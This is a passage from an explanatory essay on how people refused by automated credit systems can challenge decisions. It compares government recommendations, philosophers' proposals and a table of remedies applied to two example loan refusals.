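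Landau and colleagues wrote their recommendations for the US government after a workshop in January 2024 with officials, technology companies, researchers and advocates. They want agencies to tell the public before adopting a system, choose techniques that affected people can understand, and involve those people throughout. Agencies would also test the appeal process on realistic cases before launch and make sure that nobody in the test ends up worse off than under the old system. If the rate of challenges was high, agencies would consider redesigning the system or shutting it down. That is sensible, but a low rate would be little evidence that the system works well, because so few people appeal.

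The recommendations were meant to build on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No one appears to have tested any of the three frameworks by comparing how many wrong decisions an operator corrected with and without it.

### Individual challenges or expert certification

Most of these remedies require effort from the person who was refused, and some philosophers think the effort should go elsewhere. Grote and Paulo argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge that laypeople can't be expected to have. They favour a medical model, in which independent institutions establish that a system is safe, much as regulators do for drugs. Taylor would shift attention to a system's effects on society. Karlan and Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation.

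Huang and Grote reply that all three approaches leave out the individual's agency, since the applicant would have no part in the checking. They admit that their own proposal is expensive, may expose trade secrets and may require more openness about algorithms than institutions now offer. They leave open how much cost is tolerable.

The drug comparison shows why certification can't replace individual challenges: a pharmacist can still give an approved medicine to the wrong patient. Certifying the bank's model would not reveal the woman's duplicated loan, but she could find it in a minute if the bank showed her the file. The critics have a stronger case with the self-employed man, who would need repayment statistics and someone to analyse them. Without these, a right to challenge the decision gives him little agency. How to divide the money between the two approaches therefore depends partly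 on whether faulty files or faulty models cause more wrong refusals. Operators could find this out by recording why they reverse decisions.

The table applies each remedy to the two refusals.

| Remedy | The woman with the wrong ratio | The man whom the model underrates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing recorded data | Reveals the duplicated loan | Finds nothing wrong |
| What-if queries | One run at 37% returns 0.52 | Show that self-employment lowers his score, but not that this is a mistake |
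| Report of disagreement among models | Misleading, since every model would use 47% | Helps if some models approve him, but they may share the flaw |
| Channel for ignored facts | Not needed, because the model already uses her ratio | Lets him send his contracts |
| Case worker | Can suggest checking the ratio | May have seen other self-employed clients refused |
| Human reviewer | Can correct the file and rerun the model if she sends payslips | May defer to the score unless he brings new facts |
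| Collective complaint | Little use, unless the credit agency duplicates many loans | Can reveal the pattern, given the bank's repayment records |
| Burden of proof on the bank | The bank cannot show that 47% is true | The bank must show that the model is accurate for self-employed people |
| Readable model | Lets her recalculate once she knows the recorded figure | Shows how much self-employment costs him |
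| Rerunnable records | Allow a run at 37% months later | Let an expert test the model that refused him |
| Independent audit | Would probably miss one faulty file | Can find the flaw if the auditor checks self-employed borrowers separately |
| No automation | A loan officer with the same file could make the same mistake | An officer might consider his contracts, or might share the model's bias |
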